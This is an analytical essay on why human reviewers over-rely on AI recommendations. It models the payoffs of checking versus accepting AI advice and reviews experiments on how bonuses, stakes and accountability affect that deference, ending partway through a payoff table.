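| | γ and β both 0.10 | γ and β both 0.25 | γ and β both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal stake, γ + β | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Lowest AI accuracy at which she accepts | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| Average result if she accepts | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Average result if she judges independently | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
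| Better choice for her | Accept | Both equal | Judge independently |

With the small stake, λ / (γ + β) is 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25, so the threshold is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. The AI's 0.80 is above that, so she accepts even though she would be more accurate on her own. With the large stake, the threshold rises to 0.875, above the AI's 0.80, so she judges independently. She switches at a stake of 0.50, the checking cost divided by her accuracy advantage, 0.05 / (0.90 − 0.80).

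Over 100 yes-or-no cases, a reviewer with the small stake accepts all 20 of the AI's errors. If a reviewer with the large stake is equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong, she accepts only 2 of the errors, but she also rejects 8 of the 80 correct recommendations. She would catch fewer errors if the cases that mislead the AI also mislead her.

Without any appeal to defaults, the rule supports the conclusion that reviewers with little at stake overrely more on AI. Holstein and colleagues emphasise that such a reviewer is not irrational and may defer even when she knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are. They expect the problem to be worst where checking is hard and rewards for accuracy are low, as in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation. Day's bosses made checking more burdensome by pressing her to work faster, so she would have needed a larger stake in accuracy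 to make careful review worthwhile.

The subject's stake counts in the rule only if the reviewer cares about it. If we multiply all the amounts by 100 and read them as euros, a check costs the clerk 5 euros in effort and is worthwhile only if she is more than 50 euros better off when she is right than when she is wrong. A wrong decision might cost the claimant 1,000 euros. If the clerk cares about that loss a tenth as much as about her own money, it adds 100 euros to her stake and she checks. If she cares a fiftieth as much, it adds only 20 euros and she approves without checking.

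The switch also makes experiments harder to interpret. This reviewer would behave the same way if her stake rose from 0.10 to 0.40, because she would accept at both levels, or from 1 to 10, because she would already be judging independently. An experiment could therefore find that a larger bonus has no effect even if the rule were exactly right. A group's behavior would change more gradually, since reviewers differ in skill and in how much they dislike checking.

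A more accurate AI also raises the stake the reviewer needs for checking to be worthwhile. If the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 89%, her advantage over it would shrink to one percentage point, and the required stake would increase tenfold to 5.00. Each skipped check would then do less harm on average, but the remaining errors could still be serious for the people they affected.

The rule simplifies a reviewer's options. A clerk can glance at the invoice without working out the whole claim, and *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats checking the AI's answer as a third choice, separate from using it unchecked and solving the task alone. Suppose that, in the worked example, a quick check takes effort valued at 0.01 and makes the final decision right 87% of the time. Checking is then better than accepting the answer unchecked at any stake above about 0.14, so even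 the reviewer with a stake of 0.20 would check. Solving the task alone becomes the best choice only above about 1.33. Making a quick check possible could therefore reduce overreliance among reviewers whose stake is too small to justify solving the task alone.

The rule also assumes that a mistake is equally bad for the reviewer whether she accepted the AI's recommendation or overruled it, but reviewers are often blamed more for one of these mistakes than for the other.

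### Deference that a larger stake cannot remove

Under the rule, a larger stake reduces deference only by making the effort of checking matter less. It therefore removes deference that comes from avoiding that effort, but not deference that has other causes.

Suppose the reviewer in the example wrongly believes that the AI is right 95% of the time. That is higher than her own 90%, so she accepts the AI's answer no matter how much she has at stake, and she loses more by doing so as the stake grows. With γ and β both at 1, she gets 0.60 on average when she could have had 0.75. Bansal and colleagues assume that the user takes the AI's stated confidence as an accurate measure of its reliability, and an overconfident AI would mislead such a user in this way. Underestimating herself would have the same effect, since a reviewer who thinks she is right only 75% of the time will defer to an AI she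 knows is right 80% of the time.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, as when a clerk approves a payment without opening the invoice. A larger stake may get her to open it. In the strong form, the person knows about the evidence and follows the system anyway, as when a clerk reads an invoice for 250 euros but approves 400 because she thinks the AI must know better. Paying her for the effort of checking would not help, because she has already checked.

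Jovchevski and colleagues describe earlier research by Skitka and colleagues that suggests when each form is likely. When all the relevant information was easy to see, people's belief that computers are superior strongly predicted whether they followed advice that contradicted that information. Skitka and colleagues think attention and effort matter far more when the information is harder to get. If so, a larger stake should help most where the evidence takes some work to find. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) also cites research in which people followed AI advice against clear evidence despite bad consequences for themselves and others, so a low stake doesn't easily explain their deference.

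Over time, though, a larger stake might indirectly correct a false belief. In the simulation model with three choices, users learn more about the AI's true quality by checking its output than by using it unchecked, which gives them too favourable an impression. A clerk with a reason to check from her first day may discover that the AI is right only 80% of the time, while a colleague who started with nothing at stake may never find out. A bonus introduced a year later may come too late to change what the colleague does. This possibility is theoretical and depends on reviewers recognising the errors they come across.

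Some reviewers can't recognise the AI's errors. If a clerk would be right only 75% of the time after a full check, she does better to accept the answers of an AI that is right 80% of the time, whatever her stake. This comparison treats her accuracy as fixed, but a person with more to gain might try harder and become more accurate. Holstein and colleagues cite research on online workers in which performance pay improved quality only on tasks where extra effort made a difference.

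Very large rewards may not be enough when a task requires insight. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that most people get wrong. In one, 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman with a positive result has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but people usually guess much higher. A reviewer has to reason similarly when an AI flags a rare disease or a rare kind of fraud.

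Some students could earn up to $1.30 and others up to $130, more than a typical month's income. The larger reward made them spend about 40% more time on the problems, but it significantly improved performance on only one of the six tasks. Between 40% and 90% of answers were still wrong, depending on the task. By contrast, Enke and colleagues point out that larger stakes often change behaviour dramatically when people are acting on their preferences. That is a reason to doubt that findings about people choosing for themselves will carry over to people whose job is to find the right answer.

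The students had no AI advice, and the researchers chose the problems because they were known to produce errors. Much reviewing is easier than solving those problems. Comparing a claim with an invoice, for example, takes more patience than insight, so reviewers could catch many more mistakes if a larger stake led them to spend more time on it.

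## Experiments that change what reviewers gain or lose

If low stakes cause overreliance, people should catch more of an AI's mistakes when researchers pay them more for accuracy. Several teams have tested this since 2023, with conflicting results. This is partly because a larger stake can change a reviewer's behaviour in three ways, and researchers can't distinguish between them in most experiments.

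A reviewer with more at stake may check more, by spending longer on a case or looking at more evidence. She may use the AI's advice less, whether it is good or bad. Or she may get better at telling good advice from bad, and so accept more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones. Oversight needs this last change. More checking helps only if it makes her better at telling good advice from bad, and a reviewer who only distrusts the AI more will reject good advice along with the bad.

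In an invented example, a reviewer judges 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them.

| | Minutes per case | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | Right recommendations rejected (of 80) | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small stake | 1 | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| Larger stake: she only checks more | 2 | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| Larger stake: she only uses advice less | 1 | 12 | 23 | 65 |
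| Larger stake: she discriminates better | 2 | 8 | 4 | 88 |

Overreliance falls when a reviewer uses advice less and also when she gets better at telling right advice from wrong, but using advice less makes her much worse at her job. To show that a larger stake improves oversight, an experiment therefore has to include both right and wrong advice, and count how often reviewers reject right advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice.

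### Larger bonuses and wrong advice

The clearest evidence that money reduces overreliance comes from a maze experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023). In it, 114 online participants chose which of four exits led out of a large maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about a quarter of the time. Each participant earned $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the experiment and $0.50 in the other, in random order. Half of the participants saw only the suggested exit. The others also saw the AI's path highlighted, and the path went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

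Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned $0.50 than when it earned one cent. The estimated difference is 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46), almost certainly in log-odds, a common scale for yes-or-no outcomes. It can't be in proportions or percentage points, because another comparison in the paper, from the same kind of model, gives a difference of 41.7 with an interval reaching past 150. On the log-odds scale, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high with the one-cent bonus as with the 50-cent bonus (interval 1.5 to 4.3). For example, a participant who accepted 70% of wrong suggestions with the one-cent bonus would accept about 48% with the 50-cent bonus.

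The highlighted path made a larger difference, 2.47 on the same scale, which would bring the same participant from 70% to about 16%. Making the AI's mistakes easy to see therefore worked better than making a correct answer worth fifty times as much.

The bonus probably helped participants tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones, because anyone who traces the path through a maze will usually learn whether the AI was right. But the bonus comparison covers only overreliance, so participants may instead have become warier of the AI in general. Each participant also experienced both bonuses, which made the difference hard to miss. A salaried insurance clerk doesn't see her pay for a correct decision change in this way.

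In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used much larger samples but almost no correct advice. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose an AI model that nearly always got them wrong. In three of their experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The others had no money at stake. The table shows how the results changed with money at stake.

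| | Right answers, AI available | Right answers, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request (812 people) | 10% → 17% | 28% → 33% | 1% → 2% |
| Advice on request, with payment reminders (843 people) | 11% → 16% | 28% → 27% | 2% → 8% |
| Advice shown automatically, with payment reminders (853 people) | 7% → 14% | 27% → 27% | 1% → 7% |

Paying people who had AI advice improved their accuracy in all three experiments. When they could choose whether to see the advice, payment also led them to request it less often. In the experiment with reminders, for example, they requested it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Still, people with both the AI and a payment gave far fewer right answers than people with neither.

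Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people can use their own judgement when they have a reason to. That seems right, but the experiments can't show whether money helped people recognise bad advice. Nearly all of the advice was wrong, so participants who distrusted everything the AI produced would do about as well as those who had learned to spot its errors. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test advice that is usually correct.

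### Bonuses when the AI is often right

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly controlled whether an AI assistant gave right or wrong answers to reasoning puzzles. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants in total. In the first, access to the AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 points when they were wrong. Another experiment added immediate feedback and a payment for each correct answer.

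Wrong advice still lowered accuracy in that experiment, but Wharton Executive Education (2026), in an article on the research that quotes Nave, reports that participants with payment and feedback were far more likely to override it. Right advice added to the gains from payment. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if participants became better at telling good advice from bad. However, they received payment and feedback together, and feedback alone could teach people when the AI fails. A reviewer of insurance claims rarely learns within seconds whether she was right.

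A bonus without this advantage did much less in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of how AI assistance can help people oversee AI systems. Without AI assistance, raters were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.30). With AI assistance, raters with a bonus were slightly less accurate, but not significantly so, and the bonus did not significantly reduce overreliance. The £0.75 prize in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment had similarly little effect.

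*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found more overreliance at higher stakes. The 52 participants in the analysis decided from pictures which imaginary creatures had an imaginary bone disease. They judged 40 pictures alone and then again with AI recommendations, of which 28 were right and 12 wrong. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50, had to be more accurate to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening.

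The higher-stakes group spent longer on its decisions with the AI but was no more accurate, and it made significantly more mistakes when the AI was wrong. When the AI contradicted a correct first answer, the median participant kept that answer 42% of the time at low stakes and 33% at high stakes (p = 0.054).

The bonus rules make this result more surprising. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time, earning about £1 in the low-stakes group but nothing in the high-stakes group, where the bonus shrank to zero at 75% accuracy. The high-stakes group therefore had a good financial reason to do better than the AI. Johnson suggests that participants could not confirm their own judgements and, under pressure, deferred to the AI, possibly because this let them share responsibility with it.

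But the evidence is weak. The groups had only 24 and 28 members, and they differed significantly on only one of the main performance measures, overreliance. Both groups also gave the diagnosis a median importance of five out of five, so the higher-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake. According to Johnson's summary, participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but this goes further than the estimates support. At low stakes, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer. At high stakes, this advantage disappeared (the odds ratios of 3.09 and 0.32 multiply to about 1), so extra time did not help, but this does not mean that it did harm.

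### Two versions of a study of fake hotel reviews

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of an AI. In the October 2024 version of the study, they concluded that higher stakes improved the use of AI advice. In the February 2025 version, after collecting new data, they reported mostly harmful effects.

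| | October 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 161 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 302 workers on Prolific |
| Explanations of the AI's advice | None for 85 people, some for 76 | None for 99 people, highlighted words for 102, written explanations for 101 |
| Higher stakes compared with | Fixed pay | $0.50 for each correct answer |
| Significant effect of higher stakes | People resisted wrong advice more often | None on taking correct advice or resisting wrong advice |

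In the second version, each participant judged 24 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice and answered again. For eight of the reviews, they earned $0.50 per correct answer. For another eight, they also lost $0.80 per mistake, so being right instead of wrong was worth $1.30. For the remaining eight, they could earn the $0.50 only by answering within 30 seconds.

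The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, yet they seemed slightly worse at resisting wrong advice. The rate at which they kept a right answer when the AI contradicted it fell by 6% among people who saw no explanation and by 8% among those who saw a written one. It did not change among people who saw highlighted words, who also took correct advice more often. In the statistical models, however, the type of pressure did not predict how often people took correct advice or resisted wrong advice. It did predict overall accuracy, mainly because people rushed when they had a time limit.

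The two sets of results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. In 2024, people with higher stakes resisted wrong advice more often than people on fixed pay, which is what an employer wants from reviewers. But the effect was small and was significant only when the researchers pooled their two experiments, and people's final answers were no more accurate. The 2025 version gives no reliable evidence that the threat of losing money helped or harmed people's use of advice. The comparison also changed, and paying people for accuracy when they previously had nothing to gain may do more than raising a stake they already have. The acceptance rule allows for this, because raising the stake to $1.30 can't change the behavior of someone who already judges independently for $0.50.

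The choice of task probably matters most. People can tell these hotel reviews apart only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A reviewer who spends twice as long on one may still miss the mistake, whereas a person who spends longer on a maze will usually find it. This would explain why a larger bonus clearly reduced overreliance in the mazes but had little effect in the reviews.

This comparison is still between different experiments, with different participants and payments. A better test would vary the bonus size and the ease of checking together. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied both but analysed each separately, so they did not test whether the bonus worked better when the highlighted path made mistakes easier to see.

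### Paying people to judge for themselves

In all of these experiments, participants earned the same for a correct answer whether they worked it out themselves or accepted the AI's. Holstein and colleagues tried paying for independent judgement. They divided 180 online participants equally among three payment schemes and gave them five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. They could accept the answer or solve the task themselves on a new screen, which showed the categories but not the AI's answer.

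- **Accuracy only:** £0.06 for each correct answer.
- **Fixed bonus:** £0.03 for each correct answer, plus £0.03 if the participant had chosen to solve the task.
- **Targeted bonus:** £0.03 for each correct answer, plus £0.06 if the participant had chosen to solve the task, but only for photographs on which the AI's confidence was low.

Participants could earn at most £1.80 under each scheme, so the researchers varied what they rewarded and not how much was at stake.

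| | Accuracy only | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted where the AI usually does better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted where people usually do better than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
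| Correct where people usually do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The fixed bonus made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer, but it did not make them more accurate. One reason is that they could collect the bonus without thinking. Suppose a participant believes the AI has an 80% chance of being right about a photograph. If she accepts its answer, she earns 2.4 pence on average. If she presses "solve" and enters the AI's suggestion from memory, she earns 4.8 pence for an extra click or two.

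Some participants described copying the AI's answer. Not every matching answer was a copy, since a person who studies the photograph may reach the same answer as the AI. But the rate of matching answers was more than twice as high as under the accuracy-only scheme, where nobody could gain by copying. The drop in acceptance from 50.5% to 13.0% therefore overstates how much more people judged for themselves. An insurer that paid clerks for each claim they marked as "independently reviewed" would encourage the same kind of copying.

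The targeted bonus did better because it paid for effort where people could improve on the AI's answers. Accuracy rose by more than seven percentage points on the photographs that people usually classify better than the AI. It also rose from 81.4% to 87.1% on those the AI usually classifies better, even though participants accepted fewer of the AI's answers there.

However, the accuracy results are probably less certain than they look. Holstein and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the overall gain from the targeted bonus, but the gain is only 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally be far from significant with 60 people in each group. The researchers gave more weight to participants with more consistent results, which seems to have made the estimates look too precise. The change in how often people accepted the AI's answer is too large to depend on the weighting.

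The targeted scheme also works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. When the AI is confident but wrong, the reviewer gets no bonus for checking, and these may be the mistakes she is most likely to miss. Participants under this scheme reported a higher mental load and finished fewer photographs, about 24 compared with 25 under the accuracy-only scheme and 27 with the fixed bonus.

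### Physical danger and serious consequences

Experiments can raise the stakes with a feeling of danger as well as with money. Onnasch's *To (Dis)agree with Automation* describes an experiment in which people worked with automation in virtual reality at a height of 0.5 or 70 metres. They monitored the automation significantly more at 70 metres. This is good evidence that feeling in danger makes people check more, even when they know they can't really fall. It doesn't show that they became better at telling right advice from wrong, because people can monitor a system closely and still misjudge what they see.

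Serious consequences can also make people avoid AI. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) found that participants avoided an algorithm more often when the decisions described to them had more serious consequences. Where the algorithm is the better choice, avoiding it lowers the chance of success when success matters most. Filiz and colleagues call this the tragedy of algorithm aversion.

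The decisions differed in other ways too. For example, people may dislike self-driving cars for reasons unrelated to the danger of a crash, and may feel differently about an algorithm on a dating platform. A follow-up working paper, *When it really matters* (2024), accepts this criticism and compares two situations that differ only in how serious the consequences are. Its subtitle repeats the earlier conclusion that "algorithm aversion occurs most often when it is most harmful".

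These participants also had a different kind of stake from someone who earns a bonus, because the researchers changed what the decision meant in the story and not what participants themselves stood to lose. For a reviewer, this would be the subject's stake. Deciding whether to use an algorithm at all also differs from reviewing its recommendations one by one. A hospital manager may refuse to buy an AI system because a missed tumour could kill someone, while a radiologist who already has the system may still accept its readings.

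Experiments with simple decision aids found that money can have the same effect. In the 1980s, the psychologist Hal Arkes and colleagues gave students a rule that was right in most cases. Students who could earn money for accuracy used the rule less and did worse than students who could not, apparently because they tried to beat the rule. In 1990, Robert Ashton found that incentives helped auditors who had no decision aid more than auditors who had one.

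A larger stake does not always make people defer less, since Johnson's high-stakes participants deferred more to wrong advice. A person with a lot to lose may look for the safest choice, which could be her own judgement if she distrusts the AI, or the AI's if she distrusts herself. Even if a larger stake always reduced deference, it would help where the AI is worse than the reviewer and do harm where the AI is better.

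### Cents per answer and a stake in one's own health

The argument began with people deciding whether to be vaccinated against a disease that could kill them, whereas the participants in these experiments could usually win or lose a few cents or pounds. The stakes differ in more than size, and a small payment may sometimes influence a person more than a risk to their health.

A bonus is certain and immediate, and participants can't overlook it if the researcher shows them "50 cents for a correct answer" before every question. Damage to a person's health may come years later or not at all, and they may never connect it with a particular decision. Most Medicare members who stood to lose over a thousand dollars' worth of drugs kept the plan they had, perhaps because nothing drew their attention to the loss at the right moment.

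Small payments may also work for reasons other than their value. In the maze experiment, the standard pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. People in the pilot studies solved 83.5% of mazes on their own, and the AI was right about three quarters of the time. With a 50-cent bonus, a participant who solved a maze instead of accepting the AI's suggestion would therefore have earned only about 4 cents more on average, the standard pay for about 13 seconds. A large maze probably takes longer than that to solve, yet the bonus still reduced overreliance. Participants may have thought the AI was worse than it was, or they may have taken the bonus as a sign that the researchers cared about accuracy. If the second explanation is right, an employer might achieve something similar by explaining why a case matters.

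In other ways, a few cents are a poor substitute for a stake in one's health. A woman who fears she has cancer may be too frightened to judge an AI's reading of her scan calmly, and a bonus doesn't cause that kind of fear. Researchers also can't let participants suffer serious losses. Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50 in the end, and Haduong and Smith guaranteed their participants at least $20 an hour. Even the students in Enke and colleagues' Nairobi experiment, who could win a great deal, didn't risk a loss.

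Like the insurance clerk, a participant who can earn a bonus is trying to find the right answer, not choosing what she wants. Experiments with bonuses can therefore test whether reviewers over-rely on AI more when they have little to gain from accuracy, but not whether they do so for the same reason that people keep a pre-booked vaccination appointment.

Researchers could come closer to a real personal stake by having people check AI work that affects them. For example, participants could review two tax returns prepared by an AI, their own and that of a stranger with a similar income. The researchers would plant errors in both and correct them before anyone filed the returns. Some errors would make the taxpayer pay too much, and others too little. If a personal stake helps people tell errors from correct entries, they should find more errors of both kinds in their own return than in the stranger's.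 If it only makes them protect their interests, they should mainly find more of the errors that make them overpay. People also know more about their own finances, so participants would need the stranger's documents and enough time to study them.

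## Accountability and blame

Few employers pay reviewers a bonus for each correct decision, but any employer can ask reviewers to explain their decisions. The insurance clerk might hear on Monday that her supervisor will pick ten of her claims on Friday and ask how she arrived at each payment. Her salary stays the same, but her reputation, and perhaps her job, now depends on her decisions.

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone else. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, distinguish it from responsibility, the duty to complete a task, which a person can take on without anyone asking for her reasons. They also explain that working with a machine might weaken a reviewer's sense of responsibility, because people who share a task tend to leave some of the effort to their co-workers and seem to do the same with automated systems. If this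 causes overreliance, making one person answer for the result should reduce it.

### Students and pilots with an unreliable aid

Much of the early research used simulated flights. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to report their position at points on a map and press buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right.

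Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 among students without it. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they underrated the aid, thinking on average that its instructions were correct 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Overall, the aid raised their correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

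These students were taking part for course credit and did not expect to explain their mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) added that expectation in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission, the study's measure of automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues attribute this to more careful thinking, which led the students to check the aid's recommendations more often.

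This is good evidence that a personal stake can reduce overreliance even when no money is involved. But it probably matters that the students had to answer for their accuracy or for the task as a whole. Debby Day, the doctor who reviewed cases at Cigna, had to answer for her speed, and more pressure of that kind would have left her less time to check.

By contrast, imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance in the airline-style simulations described in *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The pilots' own sense of accountability seems to have mattered more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers both students and commercial pilots, reports that people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors.

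However, researchers can't randomly assign how accountable pilots feel. Conscientious pilots may feel accountable and also check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Pilots are also already accountable for their flying at work, so an extra reminder in a simulator may not have made them feel much more accountable.

### When the audience's view is known

Accountability can change what people conclude as well as how hard they think. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including the death penalty and university tuition. Some believed their answers were confidential, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half wrote down their thoughts before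 stating their opinions, and half afterwards.

Among those who wrote first, people facing a listener whose politics they did not know showed the most complex thinking. Their notes averaged 2.05 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.56 for people who answered in confidence. A score of 1 means the writer saw only one side of an issue, and 3 means the writer recognised competing considerations. People who knew the listener's politics showed less of this improvement and instead moved their opinions towards the listener's. Their opinions averaged 5.5 for a liberal listener and 4.4 for a conservative one, on a seven-point scale where higher scores are more liberal, compared with 4.8 for people who answered in confidence.

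Once people had committed to an opinion, accountability made their thinking simpler. The complexity score was 1.64 for people whose answers were confidential and 1.39 for those facing an unknown listener. The accountable people seem to have put their effort into finding reasons why they were right.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 research review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that accountability improves judgement only under particular conditions. In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, a 2017 interview with the journalist Julie Beck, Tetlock says that most forms of accountability do not help. For accountability to help, people must expect, before they decide, that they will answer to someone whom they respect and whose views they do not know. They must also be free of pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Beck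 adds, from Tetlock's review, that it helps if they think this person is well informed and cares about accuracy.

A clerk who reviews AI recommendations often works under different conditions. Her employer chose the AI system, and a manager may have had to defend its cost, so the clerk can guess that the manager wants her to approve most of its figures. If she responds to accountability as the participants in the political experiment did, she will move towards the AI's answer because she thinks the manager prefers it. An employer who wanted more careful reviews could tell the clerk, before she opens the claim, that she will be questioned by someone whose opinion of the system she doesn't know.

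Two reviewers in the same company may also have to justify their decisions to different people. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, gives the example of an advertising agency, where research staff are likely to favour numbers and creative staff empathy and personal judgement. Having to justify a decision can push each manager further towards the method her own colleagues favour. At an insurer, it might therefore make a data analyst trust the AI's figure more and an experienced loss adjuster trust it less, whether or not the figure was right.

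### Answering for the result or for the method

A supervisor can ask whether a clerk's payment was correct or how the clerk arrived at it. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter on intelligence analysts, calls the first outcome accountability and the second process accountability. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people performed better when held accountable for the process, but not when held accountable for the outcome.

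Outcome accountability may not discourage overreliance, even though it punishes reviewers for the errors they let through. Tetlock and Mellers report a concern that it may lead people to copy one another to avoid being singled out. Fund managers, for example, may make the same investments as their peers because nobody can fire them all. Reviewers who share an AI system can get similar protection by accepting its output. If forty clerks approve the same wrong figure, their employer will probably blame the software, but a clerk who enters her own wrong figure has nobody to share the blame with.

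People can also improve their measured results without doing better work. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who earned bonuses only if profits rose from the previous year, so they shifted shipments and payments between years. A clerk whose bonus depended on her error rate could lower it by leaving the difficult claims to her colleagues.

Process accountability avoids some of these problems, because a clerk gets credit for reading the invoice even when she reaches the wrong answer. It also works where nobody can establish the right answer, as with many hiring decisions. Its weakness is that people can follow a procedure without thinking. A clerk who must record that she opened every document can open them all without reading them, much as the participants in Holstein and colleagues' experiment pressed "solve" and then entered the AI's answer. Tetlock and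 Mellers do not recommend one system for every organisation, and they want field trials before anyone adopts either.

They also list ways in which accountability can make judgement worse even when people are trying hard, such as by making them avoid risk or give weight to information of little use. For instance, a clerk preparing to justify a payment might collect details about the claimant's furniture that have no bearing on the cost of the damage, which would make her file look more thorough without improving her figure.

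### Telling recruiters that they are responsible

Employers and legislators often take the easier step of telling reviewers that the decision is theirs. Kupfer and colleagues tested this on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who imagined that they were recruiters. In each of two tasks, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it had not recognised an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the pages behind the overall ratings.

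Everyone received general information about the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking all the relevant information was essential. Another group read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, and that participants had to verify the dashboard's assessment and were responsible for the decision. This group also expected to answer questions about their reasons afterwards.

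| | General information only | Warning about errors | Told of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second task | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds spent on applicants' chatbot interviews, second task | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
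| Participants' rating of their own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning about errors significantly increased some kinds of checking. The responsibility message did not, although it apparently made participants feel more responsible. Those who read it agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard out of a sense of responsibility.

Neither message led people to choose significantly better applicants. The tasks were easy, with every group averaging more than four out of five, so there was little room to improve. People who opened more pages tended to choose better, which suggests that checking would have helped in a harder task. The error warning also made participants rate their own decisions more highly than the general information did. This is a minor concern for employers, since reviewers who are more confident but no more accurate may be harder to correct.

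The results are weak evidence that responsibility has no effect. Each group had only about 30 members, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 fewer to 8 more detailed pages for the responsibility group than for the group with general information. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, so everyone may have felt somewhat accountable. The comparison between the two messages is still useful because both told participants to verify the dashboard, but only one gave them a reason to think they would find something wrong.

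Responsibility may even worsen managers' use of AI. Haduong and Smith summarise a survey by Gazit and colleagues (2023) in which the pressure of responsibility overrode managers' logical reasoning and led to less appropriate reliance on AI. Unlike Kupfer and colleagues' students, the managers had real responsibilities, but the survey recorded only how they said they would behave. Less appropriate reliance can mean following bad advice more or following good advice less, so the finding does not clearly support or contradict the idea that a larger stake reduces deference.

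### When overruling the AI carries more blame

The acceptance rule treats all of a reviewer's mistakes alike, but her employer may not. A clerk who approves a wrong figure can say she followed the system her employer gave her, but she has no such excuse if she replaces a correct figure with a wrong one.

In the earlier example, the reviewer would be right 90% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. She gains 1 from a correct decision, and checking reduces her payoff by 0.05. If she loses 1 for any mistake, accepting is worth 0.60 on average and judging independently is worth 0.75, so she judges for herself. Raising her loss to 3 for mistakes of her own, but not for mistakes she makes by accepting, reduces the value of independent judgement to 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.55. Accepting is still worth 0.60, so she now defers to the AI even though she has more to lose than before.

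This calculation slightly overstates the risk of judging independently, because some of her mistakes will match the AI's, and nobody can accuse her of overruling it in those cases. If the cases are yes-or-no questions and her errors are unrelated to the AI's, she will wrongly overrule it in 8% of cases and wrongly agree with it in 2%. Independent judgement is then worth 0.90 − 0.24 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.59, still just below 0.60. The table uses this more exact method.

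| Gain from a correct decision | Cost of a wrong acceptance | Cost of a wrong override | Value of accepting | Value of judging independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
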